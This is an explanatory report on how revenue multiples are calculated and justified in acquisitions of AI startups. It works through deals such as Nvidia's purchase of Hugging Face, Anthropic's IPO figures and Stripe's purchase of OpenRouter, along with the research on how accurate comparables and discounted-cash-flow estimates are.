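# Valuation multiples in acquisitions of AI startups, and whether prices reflect scarce users and data

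## What a revenue multiple is and what is being bought

A valuation multiple is the price of a company divided by one year's figure from its accounts, usually its revenue or profit. Bankers, investors and journalists use multiples to compare companies of different sizes, much as house buyers compare prices per square metre. In *AI Valuation Multiples 2026* (2026), a report from the advisory firm Aventis Advisors, Ansari found that private software companies sold between 2015 and 2025 had a median price of 3.4 times a year's revenue.

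Some buyers of AI startups have gone far above that. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the company's annualised revenue of $150 million. The size of that multiple depends partly on which price and revenue figures one uses, since each has several defensible values. It also depends on what the buyer hopes to earn from owning the company, much of which may never pass through the company's own sales.

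### Enterprise value

Enterprise value is the price of the whole business, calculated as the value of its shares plus its debt, minus its cash. Debt and cash are included because the buyer takes on both. If a buyer pays $32 million for the shares of a firm that owes $5 million and has $2 million in the bank, the firm's enterprise value is 32 + 5 − 2 = $35 million. A revenue multiple is enterprise value divided by one year's revenue, so if the firm sold $5 million worth of software last year, its multiple is 7.

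Press reports mostly skip the adjustment and divide the announced price by revenue. This makes little difference for Hugging Face. The company has raised $395 million in total, and even if it still held all of that and owed nothing, its multiple would fall only from 86 to 84. The adjustment matters more for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. PitchBook (2026) compared a valuation of $965 billion with annualised revenue of $47 billion, a ratio of 20.5. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Subtracting that leaves about $833 billion before adding any debt, or a little under 18 times revenue.

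Anthropic's valuation comes from a funding round, in which investors buy a small share of a company and the price of that share implies a value for the whole. In a control acquisition, the buyer takes all or a majority of the company. Ansari finds much higher multiples in funding rounds than in outright sales, so a funding-round valuation is a poor guide to what an acquirer would pay. Anthropic is still a useful example because its application to list on the stock market contains quarterly accounts, which most startups keep private.

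### Why buyers use revenue

Buyers price a company with steady earnings on its profit, usually its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Ansari notes that most AI companies have little profit yet, so buyers price them on revenue instead.

Anthropic's accounts show that early profit can be a poor base for a valuation multiple. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. It made an operating loss of roughly $1.67 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The loss gives no meaningful multiple, while multiplying the next quarter's profit by four would have given a multiple of operating profit near 250. The multiple also depends heavily on which measure of profit is used. Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion,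 but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The company also reports an adjusted operating margin of 10%, which excludes the cost of shares given to staff.

Revenue moves more smoothly than profit and is rarely negative, but it leaves out costs. Two startups with $100 million of revenue and the same price have the same multiple, even if one spends $20 million serving its customers and the other spends $90 million. Anyone who pays a multiple of revenue is therefore guessing at the profit margin the company will eventually reach.

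### Which year's revenue

Trailing revenue is a company's revenue over the last twelve months or its last financial year. Run-rate revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Forecast revenue is what the company or its investors expect for a coming year. The three figures are close in a mature business but can differ many times over in a fast-growing one.

There is no standard formula for a run rate. According to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic takes its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. For example, $2 billion of usage sales and $500 million of monthly subscriptions would give $26 billion + $6 billion = $32 billion. Only the $6 billion is annual recurring revenue (ARR) in the strict sense, since customers who pay by usage can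 cut back the next month. Investors often use "ARR" for the whole sum, as PitchBook does with Anthropic's $47 billion.

The table compares the $965 billion valuation with five revenue figures for Anthropic. The 2025 and quarterly figures come from Rijo's account of the filing, and the May run rate comes from Fortune (2026). The last row uses the level that Anthropic's annualised revenue looked set to pass during 2026, according to Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

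| Revenue used | Amount | $965 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 210 |
| Twelve months to June 2026 | $19.7 billion | 49 |
| Second quarter of 2026, times four | $46.2 billion | 21 |
| Run rate in May 2026 | $47 billion | 21 |
| Run rate expected during 2026 | over $65 billion | under 15 |

The same price is therefore 210 times revenue or less than 15 times, depending on which year's revenue is used, and both figures can be accurate. A reader learns very little from a multiple without knowing the year.

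Small companies can show even wider gaps. OpenRouter, whose software sends customers' requests to whichever AI model suits them, agreed in August 2026 to sell itself to the payments company Stripe. SiliconANGLE gives OpenRouter's annualised revenue as roughly $19 million at the end of 2025 and near $50 million in March 2026. It had evidently risen again by the summer, when Efrati and Palazzolo calculated in *OpenRouter Financials Suggest Steep Price For Possible Acquirer Stripe* that a price near $10 billion would be about 70 times recent annualised revenue, which implies revenue of about $140 million. One price that newspapers reported, $7.5 billion, is about 395 times the December figure, 150 times the March figure and a little over 50 times the summer figure.

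### Gross and net revenue

Many AI companies sell through or on behalf of another company, so it can be unclear how much of a sale to count as their revenue. Gross revenue counts everything the customer pays, while net revenue excludes the share that belongs to a partner or supplier. According to Axios, if a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft.

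US accounting rules permit both treatments, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The test is whether the company acts as principal or agent in the sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that this depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product, and that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers.

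The choice between gross and net reporting makes only a modest difference for the large AI developers. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower the company's revenue by 6 to 10%. But the choice can change the multiple twentyfold for a company that passes most of the money it collects on to others.

Customers of a hypothetical model router spend $1 billion a year through it on models from many suppliers. The router keeps 5% as its fee and passes the other $950 million to the suppliers. A buyer pays $7.5 billion for the router, which has no debt or cash.

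- On gross revenue of $1 billion, the multiple is 7.5.
- On net revenue of $50 million, the multiple is 150.

The gross figure misleadingly makes the router look like a fairly ordinary software company. A software company with $1 billion of revenue might keep most of it after paying for hosting, while the router has $50 million from which to pay its staff and everything else. Net revenue is therefore the better base for judging what the business could earn. Gross revenue is still useful because it shows how much spending the router handles, and so how much it would gain from a higher fee. But competition could also force the fee down. If it fell from 5% to 4% and customers spent the same amount, net revenue would drop to $40 million and the buyer would have paid 187.5 times net revenue, while the gross multiple would stay at 7.5.

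### What counts as the price

The price used in the ratio also depends on what is counted as payment for the company. In the $12.93 billion Hugging Face deal, Nvidia will pay about $11.9 billion to the company's investors and set up a share-based programme worth up to $1 billion for employees who join Nvidia, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Buy Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion in Open-AI Push* (2026). Staff receive such retention awards only if they stay, so the awards are closer to future wages than to a payment for the company as it stands. The multiple is 79 without them and 86 with them.

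An earn-out, an extra payment that the sellers get only if the business meets agreed targets after the sale, has a similar effect. If a startup with $20 million of revenue sells for $300 million, plus $100 million if usage doubles by a set date, the price will turn out to be either 15 or 20 times revenue, depending on whether it meets the target.

A price is also harder to establish when the buyer pays in its own shares. Newcomer's *The Week In Short* reported that SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion in stock. If a contract fixes the number of shares, a 10% fall in the buyer's share price before closing cuts the value of a deal that size by $6 billion. If it fixes the dollar value, the buyer hands over more shares instead. A private buyer's shares are harder to value because they have no daily market price. Stripe is private and is paying for OpenRouter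 largely in stock, and neither company disclosed a price. Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, put it at more than $7 billion, the New York Times at $7.5 billion (as quoted in The Next Web's *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more*), and Axios at more than $8 billion (*Scoop*, 2026). On the March revenue of $50 million, these prices give multiples from 140 to 160, a small range compared with the one produced by changing the date of the revenue.

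### Who is for sale, and who buys

The companies in these deals do different jobs. Model makers, such as Poolside, train their own AI systems. Poolside publishes models that anyone can download, and Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* describes Poolside's $6 billion deal with Nvidia as a structured agreement. Hugging Face is a model hub, where people store, find and test models that others have made. Routers such as OpenRouter connect customers with model suppliers; Stripe counts more than 400 models from over 80 providers on OpenRouter. Companies like Cursor sell coding tools, and suppliers such as Scale provide the data on which developers train their models. Hubs, routers and model makers that let outsiders build on their systems are all AI model platforms, meaning companies through which developers or firms find, run, route or build on AI models.

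In several of the best-known deals, the buyer did not acquire control of the company. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Tech Exits in H1 2025* (2025), Meta paid $14.8 billion for 49% of Scale, and Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding startup Windsurf and hire key staff. Google did not buy Windsurf's business, so dividing the $2.4 billion by Windsurf's revenue would give a number with no clear meaning.

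Ansari counts 1,112 control acquisitions of private AI companies from 2015 to 2025. Strategic buyers, companies that want the target for their own business, made four in five of them. Apple made the most, with 21, followed by Meta with 11 and Microsoft with 9. Chipmakers, software platforms and consultancies also appear near the top. Investment funds and the companies they own made the remaining fifth, compared with a third of all software acquisitions. Funds usually borrow part of the price and repay the loan from the target's profits, which rules out most AI startups. Of the 895 named buyers, 798 bought only one AI company in the eleven years.

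### Stand-alone value and synergy

A fund and a strategic buyer can look at the same accounts and reach very different prices. Both start from the stand-alone value, which is what the company would be worth if it stayed independent. The strategic buyer can add synergy, the extra profit that arises only when buyer and target are combined. The most a buyer can pay without losing money is then

highest sensible price = stand-alone value + value of the synergy to that buyer.

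A rough split of the Hugging Face price suggests how large the second term may be. Investors last valued the company at $4.5 billion, in 2023. That figure is three years old and comes from a funding round, so the stand-alone value in 2026 could be much higher or lower. Taken at face value, it accounts for 30 of the 86 years of revenue in the price. The other 56 years, about $8.4 billion, would have to come from growth since 2023, from synergy, or from Nvidia paying too much.

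Estrada (2026) interprets the price as payment more for a strategic position at the centre of open-source AI than for the present business. The most likely source of synergy is chip sales. Fortune (2026) notes that people who download a model from Hugging Face need somewhere to run it, while the largest technology companies are designing their own chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Axios (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026) that Nvidia was trying "to protect the crown jewels", its chip sales, and estimated that seven customers provide about 70% of its revenue. If more firms ran open models on hardware they chose themselves, Nvidia could sell to more customers.

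It is unclear how much that is worth. In its note *Nvidia*, Morningstar called the deal financially immaterial to Nvidia's future results but strategically useful. In its announcement, Nvidia did not estimate the extra profit it expected, and it promised that developers could build on the platform and deploy through it without using Nvidia hardware. Any gain in chip sales therefore depends on developers choosing Nvidia voluntarily, and it would appear in Nvidia's revenue, so a multiple of Hugging Face's sales would not capture it.

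## How comparable deals are used to set a multiple

Nobody can look up what a private company would be worth on its own, so buyers and sellers estimate it from the prices of similar companies, which bankers call comparables. Bhojraj and Lee (2002), in *Who Is My Peer?*, describe multiples of this kind as easily the most common technique for valuing shares. Analysts use them in their reports, and investment banks use them when they give an opinion on whether a takeover price is fair. The calculation is a single multiplication:

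estimated value of the business = comparables' multiple × the company's own revenue.

The hard part is deciding which companies are similar enough, and what to do about the ways in which they differ.

### The method step by step

Suppose a startup sells AI software to law firms. It had $20 million of revenue over the last twelve months, and its debts exceed its cash by $10 million.

A banker first lists comparable companies, which can be publicly traded or recently acquired. The multiples of publicly traded companies move daily with their share prices. Past acquisitions are the closer match because the buyer paid for the whole company, but many buyers never publish the price. For example, the banker might find five acquisitions of legal software companies, priced at 3, 5, 6, 8 and 14 times trailing revenue.

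The banker then reduces the five multiples to one. The plain average is 7.2, raised considerably by the single sale at 14. The median, or middle value, is 6. Most published benchmarks are medians, because a few very high multiples can raise an average a lot. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide* gives a median multiple of 5 and an average of 7.3 for listed companies selling subscription software to businesses at the end of 2025. Academic researchers often prefer the harmonic mean, which averages revenue per dollar of price and then inverts the result. It gives high multiples less weight, and here it is 5.6.

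The multiple is then adjusted to fit the company being valued. Ansari's firm, Aventis Advisors, asks owners who want a valuation for their monthly recurring revenue, revenue growth, profit margin and churn, the rate at which customers leave. Growth can make a large difference. Software Equity Group's *Public SaaS Companies* (2026) gave a median of 12.7 times trailing revenue in the third quarter of 2026 for listed subscription-software companies growing faster than 30% a year, against 4.1 for its whole index. Size makes much less difference. SaaStr's *Rule of 40 Is Half Dead* (2026), a blog post on data from the advisory firm Kroll, shows the median multiple of EBITDA rising only from 16.1 to 17.3 once a company passes $100 million of revenue.

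Retention is this year's revenue from last year's customers, including anything extra they buy, as a percentage of last year's revenue. If two companies each have $20 million of revenue, and one retains 110% a year while the other retains 80%, after three years without new customers the first has $26.6 million and the second $10.2 million. A buyer would be mistaken to pay the same multiple for both. For AI companies, Ansari's firm also separates committed revenue from usage and calculates the margin left after hosting and compute costs.

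There is no fixed scale for these adjustments. Suppose the law startup is growing faster than the five comparables and keeps its customers better, so the banker settles on a multiple of 8. The business is then worth 8 × $20 million = $160 million, and its shares are worth $150 million after its debt is subtracted.

A buyer's banker could reach a much lower figure from the same five sales by leaving out the two most expensive, on the grounds that those companies were growing unusually fast. The median would then be 5 and the value $100 million. Leaving out the two cheapest instead gives a median of 8 and a value of $160 million, before any adjustment. Bhojraj and Lee see it as a weakness of the method that some practitioners call the choice of comparables an art form best left to professionals.

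### How accurate multiples are

Researchers can test the method on listed companies, because their real prices are known. *Equity Valuation Using Multiples* (Liu, Nissim and Thomas, 2002) did this for US companies from 1982 to 1999, using 19,879 firm-years (one company in one year). For each firm-year, it calculated the harmonic mean multiple of the other companies in the industry, applied it to the company's own accounts, and compared the estimate with the actual share price. The pricing error is the actual price minus the estimate, divided by the actual price. The table gives the width of the range containing the middle half of these errors, so a smaller number means a more accurate multiple.

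| Figure that the multiple is applied to | Width of the middle half of errors |
|---|---|
| Earnings forecast for two years ahead | 0.317 |
| Latest earnings, without one-off items | 0.442 |
| EBITDA | 0.553 |
| Book value of shareholders' equity | 0.602 |
| Sales | 0.738 |
| Sales, using enterprise value | 0.901 |

With forecast earnings, about half of the estimates fell within 16% of the real price. For enterprise value to sales, the multiple that buyers of AI startups use, the equivalent figure is about 45%, so a company worth $100 million would be valued between $55 million and $145 million about half of the time. This range is rough because the errors are lopsided. Sales gave the least accurate estimates of the accounting figures, which Liu and colleagues think is because revenue has limited bearing on value until expenses are considered. They could not explain why using enterprise value,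 the better measure in theory, made the estimates even less accurate.

Startups are probably harder to value than the companies in Liu and colleagues' sample, which all had analyst coverage, positive earnings and positive cash flow. When Liu and colleagues relaxed some of those conditions and more than doubled the sample, to 44,563 firm-years, the spread of pricing errors for sales multiples rose from 0.738 to 0.805. The larger sample still left out young companies without forecast profits. The test also treats stock market prices as correct. If investors overvalued a whole industry, a multiple taken from that industry could match market prices perfectly and still be too high.

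Much of the error comes from treating a whole industry as comparable. Bhojraj and Lee tried to choose better peers, using a sample of 16,447 firm-years from 1982 to 1998. They used a regression to estimate each company's ratio of enterprise value to sales from eight features, including its industry's average multiple, its profit margin, its forecast growth, its debt and its research spending. The regression gives each company a "warranted multiple", the one that companies with its features usually have. Its peers are the four companies with the closest warranted multiples, and its estimated multiple is the harmonic mean of their actual multiples.

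The equation also gives estimates of the adjustments that bankers make by judgement. On average over the 17 years, a profit margin ten percentage points above the industry's median went with a multiple about 1.0 higher, other things equal. Ten extra percentage points of forecast annual earnings growth went with a multiple about 0.3 higher. These effects were large relative to the average multiple at the time, which was only 1.2.

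Industry averages alone explained 22.9% of the differences between companies' multiples. Adding the warranted multiple and the peers chosen with it raised this to 63.0%. For multiples three years later, the figures were 17.5% and 43.1%. These percentages measure how well a method separates expensive companies from cheap ones, so they aren't directly comparable to the pricing errors of Liu and colleagues.

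Later work mostly agrees that close matching helps. Bhojraj, Lee and Ng (2003), in *International Valuation Using Smart Multiples*, a preliminary draft, repeated the exercise across the G7 countries. Their method typically more than doubled the explanatory power of matching on industry and size, and a company's best match was more often than not in another country. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, describes a similar method applied to multiples of operating profit from 1995 to 2014. The median error fell from 0.255 with industry peers to 0.203 when peers also matched on return on equity, debt, size, growth and margin. Cooper and Lambertides (2022), in *Optimal equity valuation using multiples*, found that using ten peers with similar growth rates was as accurate on average as using an entire industry.

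None of this research covers prices like those in recent AI deals. Bhojraj and Lee left out companies with less than $100 million of sales, and each year they dropped the 1% with the highest multiples. The median multiple among the remaining companies was 0.94 times sales. Applying their equation to a startup priced at 50 times revenue would mean extrapolating far beyond the data used to estimate it.

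### What buyers have paid for AI companies

A banker valuing an AI startup has few past sales to work from. Of the 1,112 AI acquisitions in Ansari's count, 22 have a published revenue multiple, and the most recent is from 2024. Their median is 7.4 times revenue, a little over twice the 3.4 for private software. The middle half of the AI multiples runs from 2.2 to 12.6, compared with 2.0 to 6.0 for software, and nine of the 22 companies sold at a multiple below the software median. Adding or removing one sale moves the AI median by about 1.

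Ansari also collected 33 headline valuations of AI companies from press reports and market estimates. Most come from funding rounds. Their median is 24.2 times revenue, and ten are above 50 times revenue.

Aventis Advisors makes its money by selling technology companies for their owners, typically for $5 million to $100 million, and it also advises some buyers. Its report on these figures invites owners to get in touch before they reply to an offer. The firm therefore gains if owners believe that AI companies fetch good prices, though Ansari warns founders that a sale offer will probably be well below the headline multiples. Ansari also excludes sale multiples above 30 as outliers, so a purchase at 86 times revenue would not be counted. Including one more sale would barely change the median, but the cut-off means that the sales data cannot show how often buyers pay 50 times revenue or more.

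Figures from other firms show a similar pattern, but they are not fully independent. Solganick (2026), another adviser on company sales, gives medians for software companies built around AI and for older subscription software, and credits them to the consultancy Finro and to Aventis.

| Median multiple of revenue | AI, acquisitions | AI, funding rounds | Other software, acquisitions | Other software, funding rounds |
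|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 7.4 | 24.2 (some acquisitions included) | 3.4 (all private software) | not given |
| Solganick | 11.5 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

The size of the AI premium depends on which software figure is used for comparison. S&P Global (2026), using 451 Research's deal database, reports a median of 4.1 times trailing revenue for software acquisitions since 2015. The AI multiple of 7.4 is 80% above that median and nearly 120% above Ansari's own software figure.

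Recent estimates of the median multiple for software companies are further apart. S&P Global gives 3.2 for the year to 20 April. Berkery Noyes' *1st Half 2026 Software Industry Trends* (2026) gives 2.9 for the first half, and Silverpeak's *H1 2026 Software M&A Report* (2026) gives 2.2 for the four quarters to mid-2026. Kroll's *Global Software Sector Update* (2026), published that summer, gives 6.0, but only for purchases by strategic buyers. The highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest. Each firm counts a different set of deals, and a banker can choose among the estimates.

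### Why funding rounds show higher multiples

Ansari's median price per dollar of revenue is three times as high for funding rounds as for acquisitions, even though acquirers get control and might be expected to pay more. The main reason is probably that the two medians cover different companies.

The typical AI acquisition is small. Ansari's median deal size is $23 million, and three in four deals with a disclosed size were below $100 million. The headline list contains companies such as Anthropic, Harvey and Databricks, some of the most successful in the industry. Struggling companies seldom appear on such a list because they are not raising money, and they can keep an old valuation for years until they try to. *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins, 2026) covers 1,743 unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more. Only 614 had raised money in the previous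 twelve months, and 47.6% had gone more than two years without a new price. Those that raised in the first half of 2026 had a median valuation 2.2 times that of their previous round, and only six raised at a lower valuation.

Acquisition multiples cover both thriving and failing companies. Founders who can raise money at 24 times revenue have little reason to sell at 7, so the companies that sell at ordinary multiples probably include many that investors had turned down.

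Selective disclosure affects both medians. Berkery Noyes tracked 5,198 software deals between 2024 and mid-2026, and the parties disclosed financial terms in 1,070 of them, about a fifth. Only 2% of the AI acquisitions have a published revenue multiple. Sellers who got a good price have more reason to announce it than sellers who only recovered their investors' money, so the median for all 1,112 acquisitions may well be below 7.4, but nobody has the figures to check. Every AI sale with a published multiple in Ansari's count took place before 2025. Annual investment in AI companies rose from $84 billion to $256 billion that year, and prices agreed since then may be higher.

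The way investors and the press calculate funding-round valuations also inflates them. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10 million new shares in a company that already has 90 million ordinary shares. At $10 a share, the reported valuation for all 100 million shares is $1 billion. But unlike the old shares, the new ones usually let the investor take back the $100 million before anyone else gets paid if the company is sold. If the company later sells for $500 million, the investor loses nothing, and the other shareholders divide $400 million, or $4.44 a share. Because ordinary shares lacked this protection, each was worth less than $10 on the day of the round, and the company was worth less than $1 billion.

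Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured how much the special rights attached to some investors' shares affect valuations. They used the legal filings of 135 US unicorns to value each class of share separately. Reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were more than 100% above it. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were no longer worth $1 billion. Of the 135, 15% had guaranteed recent investors a return if the company listed on the stock market, 24% had given them a veto over a listing at a low price, and 30% had promised to pay them before all other investors.

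If the same average applied to Ansari's headline companies, their median would fall from 24.2 to about 16.4, closing a little under half of the gap with acquisitions. This is only a guide, because Gornall and Strebulaev studied an earlier generation of unicorns, and investors competing for the strongest AI companies may have had to accept weaker protections. The choice of companies, disclosure and timing would have to explain the rest of the gap.

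If Hugging Face's 2023 funding round overstated the company's value by the average amount, its fair value was closer to $3 billion than $4.5 billion. Since $3 billion is 20 years of current revenue, 66 of the 86 years of revenue in Nvidia's price are left to explain, instead of 56.

### How far comparables go towards 50 times revenue

The table applies the benchmarks to Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million.

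| Benchmark | Multiple | Implied value of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Median sale of a private software company | 3.4 | $0.5 billion |
| Median sale of a private AI company | 7.4 | $1.1 billion |
| AI sale at the top of the middle half | 12.6 | $1.9 billion |
| Median headline valuation | 24.2 | $3.6 billion |
| Headline valuation, start of the top quarter | 57.5 | $8.6 billion |
| Headline valuation, start of the top tenth | 82.8 | $12.4 billion |
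| Price Nvidia agreed to pay | 86 | $12.93 billion |

Past acquisitions account for less than $2 billion of the price, and the method's ordinary inaccuracy cannot explain the rest. Applying the multiple from the median AI acquisition gives an error of 0.91 on the scale that Liu and colleagues used, where the highest possible error for an estimate that is too low is 1. If Hugging Face is growing, its revenue over the last twelve months is below $150 million, so the estimates from past acquisitions should be even lower.

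Adjusting for growth does not fix the estimate either. The fast-growing companies in Software Equity Group's index trade at about three times the multiple of the index as a whole. Tripling the median multiple for AI sales gives about 22 times revenue, which is too high because the AI companies sold were presumably already growing faster than ordinary software companies.

A multiple of 50 requires taking comparables from the top third of the headline list, which means choosing companies for their high prices and then using them to show that high prices are normal. Hugging Face is also one of the 33 companies on the list. OpenRouter may be a better comparable, since it is also an AI model platform and agreed its sale a month earlier. Its reported price, 50 to 70 times annualised revenue, would imply $7.5 billion to $10.5 billion for Hugging Face, which is reasonably close. But this doesn't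 explain why Stripe paid so much for OpenRouter, and two purchases by two very rich companies are thin evidence of a market price.

Past acquisitions can therefore support a price of perhaps 13 times revenue for a good AI company, and funding rounds, if taken at face value, can support about 24. A buyer who pays more than 50 times revenue is either counting on much faster growth than those companies had, counting on a benefit that other buyers would not get, or overpaying.

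## The growth and profit that a multiple assumes

A price of 86 times revenue can pay off only if the company comes to earn far more than it does now. A discounted cash flow analysis can estimate how much more. It values a business as the sum of all the cash its owners will receive from it, counting later cash for less. The method doesn't require comparable companies, but it depends on assumptions about growth, profit and risk.

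### A company that grows steadily

An investor who requires a return of 10% a year will pay $100 today for $110 next year, or for $121 in two years. In general, the value today of cash that arrives in n years is its amount divided by (1 + k)ⁿ, where k is the required return. Investors set k higher for riskier businesses.

Let R be this year's revenue, g its yearly growth rate, and f the cash-flow margin, which is the share of revenue left for the owners after all costs, taxes and investment. Next year the owners receive fR(1 + g), the year after that fR(1 + g)², and so on. The value of the business is

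V = fR(1 + g)/(1 + k) + fR(1 + g)²/(1 + k)² + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + k). If g is smaller than k, the terms shrink, and the endless sum equals the first term divided by 1 − (1 + g)/(1 + k). This simplifies to V = fR(1 + g)/(k − g). Dividing by revenue gives the multiple:

V/R = f(1 + g)/(k − g).

With a margin of 25%, growth of 4% and a required return of 10%, the multiple is 0.25 × 1.04 / 0.06, or about 4.3. That is close to what buyers have typically paid for software companies.

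The multiple is proportional to the margin, so halving the margin to 12.5% halves the multiple. The multiple also rises as the gap between the required return and growth narrows. Raising growth from 4% to 6% lifts the multiple from 4.3 to 6.6, while raising the required return from 10% to 12% instead lowers it from 4.3 to about 3.3.

With the same margin and a 10% required return, a multiple of 86 would require revenue to grow 9.7% a year forever, which is implausible because the company would eventually outgrow the world economy.

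### A company that grows fast, then slows

A more realistic version has revenue growing at a high rate h for n years, after which the business is worth an ordinary multiple M of its revenue at that time. Then

V/R = discounted cash flow from the first n years, per dollar of today's revenue + M × ((1 + h)/(1 + k))ⁿ.

Suppose a startup grows by 50% a year for five years without producing any cash, then becomes the mature business described above, worth 4.3 times revenue. With a 10% required return, its multiple today is 4.3 × (1.5/1.1)⁵, or about 20. Keeping 25% of revenue as cash in each of the five years would raise the multiple by 3.5, and losing 25% would lower it by the same amount. Most of the value lies in the years after the fast growth ends, so a buyer can sensibly pay a high multiple for a company that is losing money.

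### What Hugging Face would have to become

The same formula can be used to find the growth that would justify a given price. For Hugging Face, the inputs are the $12.93 billion price and the $150 million of annualised revenue that Stanciuc reports. The calculation assumes a required return of 12%, a final multiple of 6 and no cash flow for ten years.

1. At 12% a year, $12.93 billion has to grow to 12.93 × 1.12¹⁰ = $40.2 billion in ten years.
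2. A business worth $40.2 billion at 6 times revenue has revenue of $6.7 billion.
3. Going from $150 million to $6.7 billion in ten years takes growth of about 46% a year.

For scale, Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, had run-rate revenue of $5.4 billion in July 2026, according to a table in *OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026). The table below uses different assumptions.

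| Required return | Final multiple | Years of growth | Revenue needed | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 | 10 | $6.7 billion | 46% |
| 10% | 6 | 10 | $5.6 billion | 44% |
| 15% | 6 | 10 | $8.7 billion | 50% |
| 12% | 3 | 10 | $13.4 billion | 57% |
| 12% | 10 | 10 | $4.0 billion | 39% |
| 12% | 6 | 5 | $3.8 billion | 91% |
| 12% | 6 | 15 | $11.8 billion | 34% |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | $5.4 billion | 27% |

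The required return has little effect on the growth needed. The final multiple and the number of years matter more, but even the generous assumptions in the last row require 27% annual growth for fifteen years. If Hugging Face kept 10% of its revenue as cash in each of the ten years, the growth needed would fall only from 46% to 45%.

A final multiple of 6 is itself optimistic. With 4% growth and a 12% required return, the steady-growth formula implies a cash-flow margin of 46%. Even if investors accepted a 10% return by then, the margin would have to be 35%. So the first row assumes a company that, in ten years, is either extremely profitable or still growing quickly.

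Nvidia may not need any of this if the purchase raises its own chip profits. Suppose Hugging Face alone is worth $4.5 billion, its valuation in its last funding round, and Nvidia expects synergy to cover the other $8.4 billion of the price. At a 12% return and 4% growth, the extra cash flow would have to be $8.4 billion × (0.12 − 0.04), or about $0.7 billion next year, and grow by 4% a year after that. This is more than four times Hugging Face's revenue but small for a company of Nvidia's size.

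### Computing costs

Whether an AI company can reach the margins in these examples depends largely on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. An AI company has to run a model for every request, so its costs rise with its sales, whereas a conventional software company can serve one more customer at almost no extra cost.

In its note on Anthropic's planned listing, PitchBook estimated that the $965 billion valuation required gross margins of 40 to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow roughly 55 to 65% a year from its run rate of $47 billion in May 2026. PitchBook put the second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, within the required range. It also calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70 to 81%.

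The multiple falls so steeply because other costs come out of the gross margin. A company with a gross margin of 45% that spends 25% of revenue on research, sales and administration keeps 20%. At a gross margin of 35% it keeps 10%, and its multiple halves. At 30% it keeps 5%, and its multiple falls by three quarters.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has since risen from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to figures from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing contracts, so it may be temporary. These percentages can't be used to calculate a gross margin, because the spending includes computing for purposes other than serving customers. But Anthropic also went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of about $0.6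 billion in the third.

OpenAI is much further from profit. PitchBook (2026) puts its revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and its adjusted operating margin at −122%, so it spent $2.22 for every dollar of revenue. Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers*, which draws on research by its subsidiary PitchBook, says a valuation of $852 billion requires free cash flow of $95 billion to $105 billion by 2030.

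As a check on that requirement, cash flow of $100 billion in 2030, growing by 4% a year afterwards, would be worth 100 + 100 × 1.04/0.08 = $1,400 billion at the end of 2030 if investors required a 12% return. Discounted back to mid-2026, this is about $840 billion. That figure leaves out the cash OpenAI will burn before 2030, which it projects at $63 billion in 2027 alone. OpenAI's revenue target for 2030 is about $280 billion, so cash flow of $95 billion to $105 billion would be a margin of 34 to 38%, which would be strong for a mature software company.

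### Token prices

Model developers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word on average. The price of a given level of ability falls quickly as chips and models improve and rivals undercut one another. Falling prices make revenue growth harder, because usage must first grow enough to offset them. If a platform's average price fell by 80% in a year, customers would have to use 7.3 times as many tokens for its revenue to grow by 46%.

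Lower prices do not have to reduce margins if costs fall as well. A developer that charges $10 for a million tokens and spends $5.60 to produce them has a gross margin of 44%. If both figures fall by 80%, to $2 and $1.12, the margin is still 44%. If the cost falls only to $1.50, the margin drops to 25%. The multiple therefore depends on whether costs fall as fast as prices, which is partly outside the company's control because a rival with more money can sell below cost for a while.

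Customers also don't necessarily choose the cheapest token. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that work done with the most expensive tokens costs the least. A better model can finish a job in fewer attempts, so its seller may be able to keep prices up. A router has less protection because its percentage fee brings in less per token when model developers cut prices, however good its service is.

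### Customers who switch

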